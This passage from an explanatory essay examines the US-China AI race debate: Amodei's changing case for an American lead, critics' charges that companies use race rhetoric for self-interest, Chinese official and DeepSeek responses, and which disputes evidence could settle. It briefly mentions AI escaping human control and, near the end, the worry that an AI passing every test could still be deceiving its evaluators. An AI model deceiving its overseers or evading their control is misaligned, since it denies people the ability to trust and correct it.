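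Amodei has consistently wanted democracies to stay ahead, but his main reason has changed. In 2024 he wanted them to use a lead to gain lasting power over autocracies. By 2026 he wanted a lead mostly for the time it would provide, which is close to Buchanan's view.

Bauschard sees a contradiction in the September essay, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but expects it to obey the CCP. Amodei partly avoids this contradiction by presenting China losing control of AI and China gaining military dominance as alternatives. Bauschard has a stronger point in asking how a better model becomes a military advantage, since a country would still have to build drones and train soldiers.

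In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei from a more cautious position. He says Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei also wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but this encourages them to copy its speed too. Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set a good example.

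### Who gains from talk of a race

Some writers attribute these disagreements to interests rather than evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim study the language of the supposed race with China in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). One of the four writes in Transformer that technology companies have used the idea of this race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation.

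Technology executives and companies have cited competition with China when seeking government money or looser rules since at least 2017. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it attracts government support.

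Companies also use the claim that America must beat China to support opposite policies, so the claim does little to settle which policy is better. Nvidia, which makes money by selling chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips, wants to stop the sales.

Individual writers have interests too. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, all of which would profit from the build-up he recommended. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history about two weeks before Part 2 appeared,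 according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Critics of the race have funders as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also paid for some of the research that shaped Biden's export controls.

Having a motive to make an argument does not make the argument wrong. Motives matter most when readers have to take somebody's word, as when Altman described a secret Chinese project that outsiders could not check. They matter much less when an argument's premises are public. Anyone can compare Amodei's claim about Chinese chip production, for example, with the production figures. Motives can also conflict. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead over smaller companies, but Anthropic also delayed work on its own next model by at least six weeks, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

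### Chinese views of an American lead

Chinese officials make many of the same accusations against the United States that American officials make against China. After Amodei's September essay, Laurie Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* quoted a Global Times editorial that accused Washington of seeking "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and said that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI everywhere. WYSO reported that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings fearmongering and that its commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

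China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article on the threat a day earlier. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reports that he accused hostile forces of using AI to wage a propaganda war that endangers China's political system and ideology. Chen named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats. He seems most afraid that American AI will undermine the Party's rule, while the Global Times complains mainly about lost trade and status. An offer to share AI's economic benefits might satisfy the newspaper but would do little to ease Chen's fear.

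ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, imagines two futures. In one, AI raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, which he names after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Liu expects the second if Anthropic controls the most advanced AI, and compares that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He says he works at DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI away. Most of the Chinese comments that ChinaTalk found online supported him.

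Liu would also rather not be racing. He expects AI to match his skills within a year, but keeps going because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. American cadets gave Chalmers much the same reason for not holding back. But Liu worries about companies more than countries, as do many American critics of the industry.

These statements are a poor guide to Chinese opinion. Officials repeat the government's line, and a Chinese writer who publicly preferred American dominance could lose their career or worse. Liu stopped describing the happier future because he worried about the censors. Official Chinese writing on AI also often resembles the replacement doctrine. For example, Transformer cites a *People's Daily* article in which China's main planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.

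In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why the Chinese government, which readily suppresses minor harms, has not tried to slow AI research. It may not expect superintelligence soon, it may fear falling further behind, or it may trust its ability to step in later. Each explanation fits what Beijing has done so far, so people tend to choose the one that suits their view of the Party.

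### Nationality and double standards

Most of the writers who want an American lead are American, and Liu is Chinese. Loyalty may partly explain this, but people in different countries also face different dangers. A Taiwanese writer, for example, has good reason to fear Chinese dominance. Language also matters, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a rival to humanity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that American officials who rely on the race story have an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities.

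A more avoidable mistake is to compare one country's ideals with the other's conduct. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that US companies "are carefully preventing". Yet the same essay describes the Hugging Face break-in and says that similar, less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He was comparing what American companies try to do with what he expects Chinese companies to do. He may be right that Chinese companies would be less careful, but to show it he would have to compare the two groups' records.

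Liu makes the same mistake in reverse. He compares DeepSeek's ideal of AI for everyone with the power that Anthropic might gain, but leaves out the political censorship that DeepSeek builds into its models. People who say that an American victory would put "democracy" in charge of superintelligence also make this mistake, since the system would answer to particular officials or executives. It would be fairer to compare the American and Chinese constitutions, which both promise free speech, and then compare what each government does. The United States would still do much better on civil liberties at home, though not on the use of force abroad.

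### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The quickest disagreement to settle may be whether an American slowdown would hand China the lead. Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese companies would continue at roughly the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they might slow down too, because they depend on following the United States, through distillation and in other ways. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

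Suppose learning from American models gives Chinese companies six months of progress. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait that much longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though according to ChinaTalk they probably would not eliminate it. Researchers could test how delays affect the gap by measuring it before and after them, but they would need delays longer than six weeks to see much.

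Evidence should also settle how soon AI can do most intellectual work, since the predictions cover only a few years. Jeffrey Ding's view that countries adopt such technologies slowly will be tested in the same way. It is harder to establish whether China is racing towards superintelligence, but a secret national project would need large amounts of chips and electricity, both of which leave traces.

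Evidence about loss of control can change minds, as the Hugging Face break-in changed Amodei's, but it may never settle the question in time. If an AI system behaves well in every test, an optimist will conclude that alignment is working, while Yudkowsky and Soares would still suspect deception. Better tools for seeing how a model reaches its decisions would narrow this disagreement more than further tests of behaviour. Nobody can test how the CCP, or an American president, would behave with a decisive advantage. Past conduct offers some guidance, but neither has ever had so much power.

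Other disagreements are about values. Evidence cannot settle how many years of delayed cures are worth a given reduction in the risk of extinction, or whether a comfortable life without political freedom is nearly as good as a free one. It also cannot settle how much a government should care about foreigners, or how much anyone should care about people who will live in a million years. Two people who agreed on every probability in the break-even calculation could still disagree about whether to race, because they differed on how bad a rival's victory would be.

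People often argue about a forecast when their underlying disagreement is over values. Asking what evidence would change their minds can reveal this. Someone who would still want to race if China had the safer laboratories mainly objects to Chinese rule. If solving alignment would not end a person's opposition to racing, they are probably worried about what the winner, even their own country, would do with its power.
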